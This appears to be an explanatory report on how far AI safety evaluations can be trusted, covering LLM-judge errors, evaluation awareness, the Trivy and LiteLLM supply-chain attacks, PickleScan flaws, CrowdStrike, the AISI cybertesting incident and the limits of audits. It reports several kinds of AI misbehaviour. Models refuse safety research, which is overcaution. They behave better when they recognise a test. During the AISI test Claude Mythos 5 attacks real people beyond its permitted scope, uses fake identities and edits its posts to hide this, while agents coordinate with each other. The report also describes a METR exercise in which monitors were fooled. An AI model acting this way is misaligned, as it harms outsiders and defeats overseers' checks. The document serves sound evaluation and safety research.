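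But published rates of harm are based on the flagged answers. In one comparison, the method of bypassing safeguards with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers accounted for false alarms, so anyone relying on the judge would have ranked the methods in the wrong order.

The researchers also raised the judges' average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 kinds of request that were easiest to judge. This makes a benchmark more reliable but could leave out the subtler harms.

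### What counts as unsafe advice

The people in these two studies mostly agreed about what was harmful. People are less likely to agree about advice on money or health. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports how six general-purpose models judged 356 answers in English. Of these, 300 responded to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. The other 56 responded to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects.

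Pairs of judges agreed 92% of the time on whether an answer about violence or crime was safe, and 74% of the time for advice and decisions. The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.60 for violence and crime but −0.04 for advice and decisions, so the 74% agreement was no better than chance.

Agreement of 74% doesn't necessarily mean the judges can tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Suppose five judges label every answer safe and a sixth labels every answer unsafe. Of the 15 possible pairs of judges, 10 always agree, so agreement is 67% even though no judge has distinguished one answer from another. The real judges came fairly close to this. Most labelled nearly all the advice safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of it unsafe, on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice at all.

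The researchers had no human labels for these answers, so they couldn't tell which judge was right. Claude Haiku may have been applying a stricter standard. They also caution that alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Still, a developer could get a very good or very bad score for the same answers depending on which judge it chose.

Individual judges also gave inconsistent labels. The researchers had the answers translated into five other languages. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the Hindi version of an answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked them too. The researchers found this judge better at detecting what an answer contained than what was missing. That weakness is serious for a hospital, where a chatbot's answer may be dangerous because it fails to tell the patient to see a doctor.

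### Judges that keep to their own policy

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge exactly what counts as unsafe. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges, including large general models such as GPT-5.2 and smaller ones trained specifically for safety. The judges decided whether users' requests were safe under a written policy, which the researchers then changed. One version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help.

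The new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on a set of requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but the judges changed 5% on average. When the researchers left the policy out, the judges were about as accurate as they had been with the original one, which suggests that they had mostly been applying standards from their training.

The judges could generally follow instructions. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most sorted every request correctly, but some, including the Claude models, still misclassified many requests that would ordinarily count as dangerous. When the researchers kept the altered policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The judges seem to associate the word "unsafe" with a boundary learned in training, which a few paragraphs of instructions can't easily change.

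Most users won't notice when a judge follows its training instead of their instructions, because the big developers' policies are similar and probably close to what the user wants. It matters for users with unusual needs. A hospital might instruct a judge to fail any answer that suggests a dose, even a correct one. If the judge was trained to treat correct doses as harmless, it may keep passing them, and the hospital will believe it has checked answers against its own policy when it has used the judge developer's.

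None of the four studies tested Petri. Petri's judges read long, multi-step conversations, while most of the judges in these studies read one request or answer at a time. Larger models with more context may do better, or they may lose track of details in a long transcript.

### How a judge's errors hide a difference

Two figures describe a judge's reliability. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. They determine the rate of harm that a test will report:

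observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part is the harm the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Suppose a judge has a specificity of 95%, higher than any of the four judges in *Know Thy Judge* achieved on the original answers. It grades 1,000 outputs from each of two models. Model B produces twice as many harmful outputs as model A, but its style lowers the judge's sensitivity by 24 percentage points, the same drop that the stories caused in the HarmBench judge.

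| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) |
| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 56% |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 16 | about 22 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 49 | 48 |
| Observed rate | 6.5% | 7.0% |

A twofold difference has shrunk to half a percentage point, less than the results would typically vary by chance with 1,000 outputs from each model. If model B's style reduced the judge's sensitivity below 42.5%, model B would appear safer.

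Most of the judge's flags here are false alarms. For model A, 49 of the 65 flags are false, because harmless outputs are so much more common than harmful ones that wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces more false flags than correct ones. Any judge will have this problem when harm is rare, and it gets worse as models become safer. So the many false alarms in *A Coin Flip for Safety* don't by themselves prove that the judge was poor.

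### Correcting the rate with human labels

A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 2% for model A (0.015 ÷ 0.75) and 4% for model B (0.0204 ÷ 0.51). But the tester needs to know the judge's sensitivity on each model, so the judge's published accuracy on someone else's test set is not enough. Using model A's sensitivity of 80% for both would put model B at 2.7%, which would still hide most of the difference.

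A more direct method is to have people read a random sample of the flagged outputs and another of the unflagged ones. Suppose that the judge grades 10,000 outputs from model B and flags 704. People read 200 of these and find 64 harmful, or 32%. They also read 1,000 of the 9,296 unflagged outputs and find 19 harmful, or 1.9%. The estimated total is:

704 × 0.32 + 9,296 × 0.019 ≈ 402 harmful outputs, or 4.0%

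The margin of error is about 0.9 points either way. The same work on model A would give 2.0%, with a margin of about 0.5 points, so the difference between the models would be clear again.

This takes 1,200 human labels for each model. Without a judge, people would have to label about 2,600 randomly chosen outputs from model A and about 1,800 from model B to get equally precise estimates. The judge therefore saves just over half the labeling for model A but only about a third for model B, whose outputs it judges badly.

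Checking only the flagged outputs corrects for false alarms but not for harmful outputs the judge missed. Testers may still choose this method because so few of the unflagged outputs are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used it, multiplying each reported rate by the share of flags that were correct. For the two models above, this would give rates of 1.6% and 2.2%, making model B look only slightly worse than model A.

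UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests. It estimated how many cases the monitor would miss by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and reported its results as lower bounds to account for these misses.

Human labels can correct a judge only where people agree on what is harmful. They would help less with financial or medical advice, where experts may disagree about the same answer. The tester would first have to choose a standard and publish it with the rate.

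### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect judge will be scoring unrepresentative behaviour if the target model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model with this awareness may hide dangerous abilities or act more cooperatively than it would in real use.

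Evaluation awareness, in which models recognize that they are being tested, has quickly become common. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. In June, Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost none to nearly the level of American ones within months. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a broader decline, with AISI's pre-release tests indicating that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening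 faster than they had expected.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. How often the suspicion changes its behavior is a better measure, but the evidence on that is thinner. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, signals inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. A judge model did the scoring, so these figures have the same weaknesses as any others from an automated judge. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

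A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether Claude models cheat less when told that they are being evaluated. The models were given a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that a model recognises as a test could understate its misconduct about fivefold.

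Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a test at AISI in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model believes its targets are simulated. That seems right, since a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage.

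### Petri's measures against recognition

For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic tried to make the tests harder to recognise. It rewrote many of the seed instructions, adding specific names and background so that the auditor had less to invent. It also added another AI model that checks the auditor's messages before they reach the target and has the auditor rewrite any that seem unrealistic.

On Claude models, the two changes together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The rewriting alone reduced it by 21.7%, and the extra model alone by 37.2%. These figures count only cases where the target said it suspected a test. Anthropic expected that unstated suspicion had also fallen but had no firm evidence of how much. One limitation later listed in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

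Some signs that a scenario is a test can't be removed. To find out whether a model would misuse confidential information, the auditor must give it some, and that may be enough to make the model suspicious. Making the temptations less obvious also made the results harder to interpret. Several targets took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but when Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had probably just not noticed the opportunity. A lower misconduct score might therefore mean only that the test had become too subtle.

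Petri 3.0, released when Petri moved to Meridian Labs, has an add-on called Dish that replaces the simulated surroundings with real ones. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the target model runs inside the software that customers use, with its real instructions and tools, and the auditor plays only the human user. Meridian Labs built Dish with a team at AISI. So far it works with coding assistants such as Claude Code and wouldn't yet help anyone test a hospital's chatbot.

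In an earlier experiment, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor instructions, tool descriptions and code from real products. The score for how well audit transcripts passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but how often the targets cheated did not change significantly. Realism may make little difference to that kind of cheating, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise.

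## What happens when a checking tool is itself compromised?

An automated judge with a blind spot harms the people who rely on it only by giving wrong verdicts. Many security tools, however, run inside their users' systems, so an attacker who controls one can harm users even while its verdicts stay correct. In March 2026 attackers did this with Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. The damage eventually reached a company that supplies training and evaluation work to leading AI developers.

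### How attackers took over Trivy

Developers usually run Trivy in a *pipeline*, an automated series of steps that builds, tests and publishes a program. Many add it as a GitHub Action, a ready-made step that the pipeline fetches from GitHub, where the Trivy project keeps its code.

*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, dates the start of the attack to late February. The attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline and stole an access token, a kind of password for programs. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to the project's advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the replacement took a few days, and an attacker could have used one token that still worked to read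 the new credentials.

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers used this access to publish a malicious release, Trivy 0.69.4, and to alter old versions of two GitHub Actions, one that runs Trivy and one that installs it. The release went out through the project's own release system, so users received it through the normal channels. Each version of an Action has a *tag*, a name such as 0.34.0 that points to a particular state of the code. Anyone with enough access to a project can move its tags, and the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on one Action and all seven on the other. A pipeline that had used version 0.34.0 for months now ran different code under the same name.

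The attackers copied the original author, date and description onto each forged version. The forgeries had flaws, such as changes dated 2021 that built on code from March 2026, but few users would have had reason to look. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, and Aqua Security suspects that the attackers locked the tags on purpose after altering them. Users could easily take the badge as proof that nobody had tampered with the code.

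Aqua Security says the team identified and contained the attack at about 20:38, just under three hours after it began, but the advisory shows that some of the malicious code was available for longer. The table lists the exposure windows from the advisory, with the later attack on LiteLLM in the last row.

| What was malicious | From (UTC) | Until (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 19 March, 21:42 | 3 hours |
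| The Action that runs Trivy | 19 March, 17:43 | 20 March, 05:40 | 12 hours |
| The Action that installs Trivy | 19 March, 17:43 | 19 March, 21:44 | 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 22 March, 15:43 | 23 March, 01:40 | 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 | 24 March, about 11:20 | 40 minutes |

The releases on Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software, came three days after the team thought it had contained the attack. The attackers had separate credentials for the site, and on the day of the releases they also made some of Aqua Security's internal code public. This was the second time the company had wrongly believed it had shut the attackers out.

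Robert (2026), a blogger who followed the case, complains that useful detail arrived only thirteen days after the 19 March attack, although the first advisories came quickly. The delay probably mattered less than it sounds, because Aqua Security published safe versions and basic guidance on 20 March, and the most urgent advice was simply that anyone who might have run the malicious code should replace every password and key it could have reached.

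### Why a scanner is worth attacking

The attackers put a 204-line script in the Actions. Roughly the first half stole data, and the rest was Trivy's genuine scanning code, which then ran as usual and gave users the results they expected. Trivy could therefore report a program's vulnerabilities correctly just after the attackers had taken the keys needed to publish that program.

The script searched the pipeline's memory for secrets. On machines that users ran themselves, it also looked in more than 50 places where people keep cloud keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that differed from Aqua Security's by two swapped letters.

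A scanner has to read whatever it checks, so its users give it wide access, and it doesn't look suspicious when it opens many files. It also runs automatically, often every time a developer changes the code. The pipelines it runs in are especially valuable targets because many hold the credentials for publishing software, which an attacker can use to reach the victim's own users. Attackers seem to have noticed these advantages, as Aqua Security reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found a parallel compromise of the GitHub Action for KICS, another scanner.

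Trivy didn't need all this access. It had to read the program it was inspecting, but not the password used to publish the finished product. It could reach such passwords because many users ran every step of their pipeline in one place.

### Who escaped

Users who had fixed an exact version were mostly safe, but this depended on how they had fixed it. GitHub identifies each state of a project's code by a *commit hash*, a long string computed from its contents and history. Different code produces a different hash, so an attacker can't point an existing hash at new code. Pipelines that requested the Action by a recent hash kept running the genuine code. Those that requested it by version tag got the malicious code, with one exception.

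Tag 0.35.0 was the only tag the attackers did not change. Aqua Security says this was because GitHub's protection against altering releases covered it, and because it already pointed to the newest code, which the attackers were using as the base for their forgeries. Changing it might also have drawn attention to the latest release.

Even users who pinned the Action that runs Trivy to a hash could be exposed if the hash dated from before 9 April 2025. Until then, the Action fetched some of its own parts by tag, so a genuine copy could still fetch a malicious second Action.

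For the scanner program itself, requesting an ordinary version number was enough protection. The attackers added new releases without changing the old ones, so anyone who had requested 0.69.3 or earlier was unaffected, while those who had requested "latest" during the exposure windows were affected. Aqua Security's paying customers were also unaffected, because its commercial product deliberately lags behind the free version and never incorporated 0.69.4.

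### LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM, an AI gateway (software that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through a single interface), had a pipeline that used whatever version of Trivy was current. Its chief executive and chief technology officer believe that a compromised Trivy package ran during a security scan and gave the attackers LiteLLM's publishing credentials (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*).

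At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, someone published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and another, 1.82.8, soon after. According to LiteLLM, both were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00.

Dholakia and Jaff name two causes besides the unpinned version of Trivy. All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and the publishing credentials were stored there permanently as plain settings that any step could read. LiteLLM had obtained its security certificates through the compliance start-up Delve. After the compromise, it replaced its keys, paused new releases and began separating its security scans from its publishing. It found no sign of tampering when it manually checked its last 20 releases, and an outside firm that repeated the check found none either.

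The last malicious version of Trivy was withdrawn 33 hours before the first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared. This didn't protect LiteLLM, because the attackers already had its credentials and no longer needed the scanner. If they took the credentials on 19 March, LiteLLM had about four days after Aqua Security's first guidance to replace them and prevent the second attack.

LiteLLM's users included Mercor, a start-up that finds contractors and specialists who help AI companies train and evaluate their models. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which draws on several other outlets, reports that Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" that the LiteLLM attack affected. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but was investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training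 data. A group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than four terabytes of data, but Mercor had not confirmed the claim by 6 April.

So Meta had to investigate a breach that began with a scanner it may never have used, at a company two steps removed from Meta's supplier. The evidence for each step is the victim's own account, and Mercor had some interest in presenting itself as one victim among thousands. But the accounts and their dates are consistent with each other.

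### PickleScan and the clean label

A scanner can also endanger its users without any break-in, by missing what it is meant to detect. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, hosts many files in the pickle format, which can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. The site checks uploads with tools that include PickleScan, a free program that looks for dangerous code.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* (2025) describes three flaws that let malicious files pass PickleScan's checks. Researchers at the software company JFrog found the flaws, each with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. JFrog told PickleScan's maintainers on 29 June 2025, they released a fix on 2 September, and JFrog published its findings in December. For the 65 days before the fix, the maintainers knew that a clean result could be wrong, but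 ordinary users did not. This is normal when a flaw is kept quiet until a fix is ready, and announcing the flaws sooner would also have alerted attackers.

A clean label means that a particular version of a scanner found nothing it recognised as dangerous in a particular file. The file may still contain harmful code. The label also doesn't cover how the model behaves, so a chatbot that recommends fatal doses of medicine could accurately be labelled clean.

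A clean label is less reliable when attackers are trying to get around the scanner. Suppose that a site hosts a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious, and that the scanner catches 95% of those and never flags a harmless file. Fifty malicious files pass, so about 1 in 20,000 files labeled clean is dangerous. Now suppose that 200 of the malicious files were made by people who know of a flaw that always gets them through. All 200 pass, along with 40 of the other 800, and the risk rises nearly fivefold, to about 1 in 4,200. Testing the scanner on familiar malware would not reveal this increase, because it would still catch 95% of those files. Attackers can also run a free scanner on their own files before uploading them, so they have a good chance of learning whether a trick works.

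Hugging Face also displays results from outside scanners, including JFrog's. According to its documentation page *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's tool aims to reduce false alarms by analysing what the code in a model file might do before raising a warning, since such code isn't always malicious. Two scanners can therefore disagree about a file because they apply different standards, even when neither is faulty. JFrog had a commercial reason to publicise another scanner's weaknesses, but the maintainers' fix suggests that the weaknesses were real.

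The fix corrects later scans, but any file mislabeled because of one of the flaws keeps its wrong label until someone scans it again.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security tool that watches the programs on a computer and blocks those that behave like malware. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its Windows customers a new file of detection rules, and the computers that received it began to crash. Microsoft estimated that the crashes affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals, so thousands of flights and many medical appointments were cancelled.

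According to CrowdStrike's analysis of the causes, published that August, one type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm as long as the rules accepted anything in the last field. But one of the new rules required a specific value there, so the software tried to read a twenty-first value that didn't exist, and crashed. Because Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, the whole computer crashed with it.

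CrowdStrike's program for checking such files before release passed the faulty one. It was written on the assumption that customers' software would supply all 21 values. The company also sent the file to everyone at once, rather than first to a small group whose crashes could have served as a warning.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But many computers crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction, so somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. About 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

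### When a safety test harms outsiders

In AISI's July 2026 test, the danger came from the model under evaluation, Claude Mythos 5, which tried to attack outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise, run 122 times with seven models, in which the models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

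In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The attempt failed because the maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were vigilant.

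Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the use of fake identities as "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately given the models internet access, and had turned off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full abilities. Mistakes in the setup led the model to believe, in some runs, that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security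 monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

AISI's October investigation suggests that telling the model to leave outsiders alone would have helped but might not have been enough. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulator with no internet access, adding information to the model's notes on its earlier work. With 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25. They note that an evaluator would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might have more effect.

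The researchers also tested eight models on 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in such a test, so the results don't show how much the models had really improved.

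An evaluator doesn't know in advance whether a model will behave as expected. AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected". That standard is demanding, because cutting a test off from the outside world also makes it less like the conditions a real attacker would have.

Other evaluators have made similar mistakes. The four incidents Anthropic found in its own records all happened in tests from a single evaluation partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search missed one incident, from January 2026, which the company did not notice for about seven months. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these cases and AISI's had different causes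 but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", with a reservation about the monitoring.

AISI stopped its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter limits on internet access. So for about two months, governments and developers went without some of the checks they wanted most.

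AISI deserves credit for disclosing all this within a week. But it designed the test, and Anthropic built the model, so each has a stake in how people divide the blame. They have shared the transcripts with METR for an outside review. The software maintainer had no say in AISI's precautions, despite having the strongest interest in them.

### Detection, spread and recovery

| Case | How people found out | How the harm spread | What recovery required |
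|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | The project's team noticed within three hours, while users' scans looked normal | From each victim to that victim's own users | Replacing every secret the scanner could have reached |
| PickleScan | Outside researchers went looking for flaws | One malicious file at a time, to whoever loaded it | A fix, then fresh scans of old files |
| CrowdStrike | Computers crashed at once | To every Windows computer that received the file | Repairing machines by hand |
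| AISI's test | A security alert, three days after the first action | Through the internet, to strangers | Removing what the agents had left, and redesigning the tests |

CrowdStrike's failure did the most immediate damage, but its customers could see which computers had stopped and knew when they had repaired the last one. Removing the malware doesn't give Trivy users the same certainty, because a stolen password still works afterward and they may never learn whether anyone copied theirs. The safe course is to replace every password the malware could have read, which takes the same work whether or not the attackers took any. PickleScan's users are in a similar position if they loaded a malicious file before the fix, since scanning the file again won't undo what it did.

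The cases also differ in how far the harm could spread. CrowdStrike's file could crash only computers that ran Falcon, though many people might depend on those computers. The Trivy attack could keep spreading because each compromised pipeline might hold the means to attack another group of users. The compromised version of LiteLLM was available for 40 minutes, which was apparently long enough for the attack to reach Mercor.

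Pinning a tool to an exact version had a different effect in each of the three software failures. It protected many of Trivy's users. It would have left PickleScan's users exposed to flaws that the maintainers had already corrected. CrowdStrike's customers could stay a version or two behind, but those who did still received the faulty file because the setting applied to the program and not to its detection rules.

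## What does a third-party AI audit vouch for?

An auditor vouches only for what the audit covered, though customers tend to assume that an outside auditor has examined a certified company's security and found it sound. LiteLLM held two well-known security certifications when attackers stole its publishing credentials in March 2026. The same limit applies to the outside assessments that AI developers now cite for their models.

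### What limits an auditor's verdict

If the company behind the hospital's chatbot hires an auditor, the audit contract sets the scope, which may be one model, the whole product or the company itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor who is right about one part can still be wrong about the company. Developers run many versions of their models, so the auditor may test a well-behaved public version while staff use a riskier one internally. Someone may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that takes many actions in sequence. And a company may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

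An auditor with *black-box* access can only send the model questions and read its answers. *White-box* access includes the model's weights and internal workings, and *grey-box* access is in between. Auditors also need documents, logs and interviews, because a model's answers don't show whether staff followed the company's safety rules.

What an audit can vouch for also depends on who chooses the evidence. Suppose a developer made 200 release decisions in a year and skipped its own safety review in 10 of them. An auditor who checks 20 decisions at random has a 34% chance of seeing none of the 10. If the auditor checks 60, the chance is under 3%. But if the developer picks the decisions, it can hand over as many as 190 without revealing any of the 10.

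A verdict can also go out of date before it is published. AISI's first review of Claude Mythos Preview used an early version of the model. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, that version and the final one differed substantially in ability.

The standard an auditor uses matters as much as the evidence. An auditor who confirms that a company followed its own safety policy hasn't shown that the policy was strict enough. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, as well as with the company's own promises.

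Finally, the company may control what the auditor can publish. If three out of ten audits find serious problems and the company blocks those three reports, the public sees only seven clean ones, which together are misleading even if each is accurate. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, previously had to submit some of its reports to companies for approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from developers' internal use of AI, did not need that approval.

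### What METR and AISI found, and what they wouldn't conclude

The table compares an exercise by METR with two assessments by AISI. The exercise was a separate collaboration that METR also discussed in its risk report.

| | METR at Anthropic | AISI's attack test | AISI's sabotage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could an AI agent get past the software that monitors it? | Could Claude Mythos Preview attack a computer network by itself? | Would Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7 sabotage safety research? |
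| Conditions | Several weeks with access to internal systems | Simulated networks with no active defenders | Test scenarios involving safety research |
| Finding | A human expert could, with modest effort | Yes, if the network is small and weakly defended and the model already has access to it | Neither model tried to unprompted |
| Not concluded | That the wider pilot holds companies to account | Whether it could attack a well-defended network | That the models would never do so in real use |

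METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains the exercise at Anthropic. A METR researcher worked inside the company, played a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to escape the monitors. That conclusion depends on models continuing to plan in a form that people can read. AISI found in December that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that the conclusion may not hold for later models.

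METR said that its wider risk assessment, a pilot, "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR's standard measurements are also too unreliable for precise comparisons in that model's range, and that METR is developing longer tasks.

In the attack test, UK AISI gave Mythos Preview an easier target than many real companies would be. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The result is fairly good evidence about small companies with poor security, but AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

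The sabotage test had the opposite problem, because good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked to. The models may not do this unasked, but AISI could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognised a test.

The value of a clean result depends on how likely the test was to expose a bad model. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a model would sabotage research in real use, and that the test never flags a harmless model. If the test exposes nine in ten saboteurs, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If most saboteurs recognise the test and behave, so that it exposes only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%. In both cases the evaluator would truthfully report that it had found no sabotage.

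A model can also get a clean result by refusing the work, since it then has no chance to sabotage it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes tests of four earlier models as coding assistants in an imagined AI lab. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to do the safety research. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused much less often, so their clean results are probably more informative.

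### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how far readers can trust an audit of a *frontier* developer, one whose general-purpose models are no more than about a year behind the best. They define *verification* as confirming whether a specific claim is true. For example, an outsider might confirm that a chatbot's developer asked it 500 medical questions. They use *evaluation* more broadly than most testers do, for any measurement or analysis of AI systems or the organisations that run them, such as measuring how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice. A frontier AI audit, as they define it, includes both and requires deep access to non-public information.

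The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. The costs below are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, with black-box access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, staff who don't do what the documents describe, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
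| 2 (moderate) | Months, with grey-box access, logs, and interviews in several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years, with white-box access and the right to examine anything | Most concealment, and major training runs that the company hasn't disclosed | Deception that involves tampering with the auditors' monitoring, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
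| 4 (very high) | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the first two levels, auditors can find mistakes but probably won't find well-hidden lies. A level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. Level 2 auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Level 4 is meant for cases where that assumption would be reckless, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

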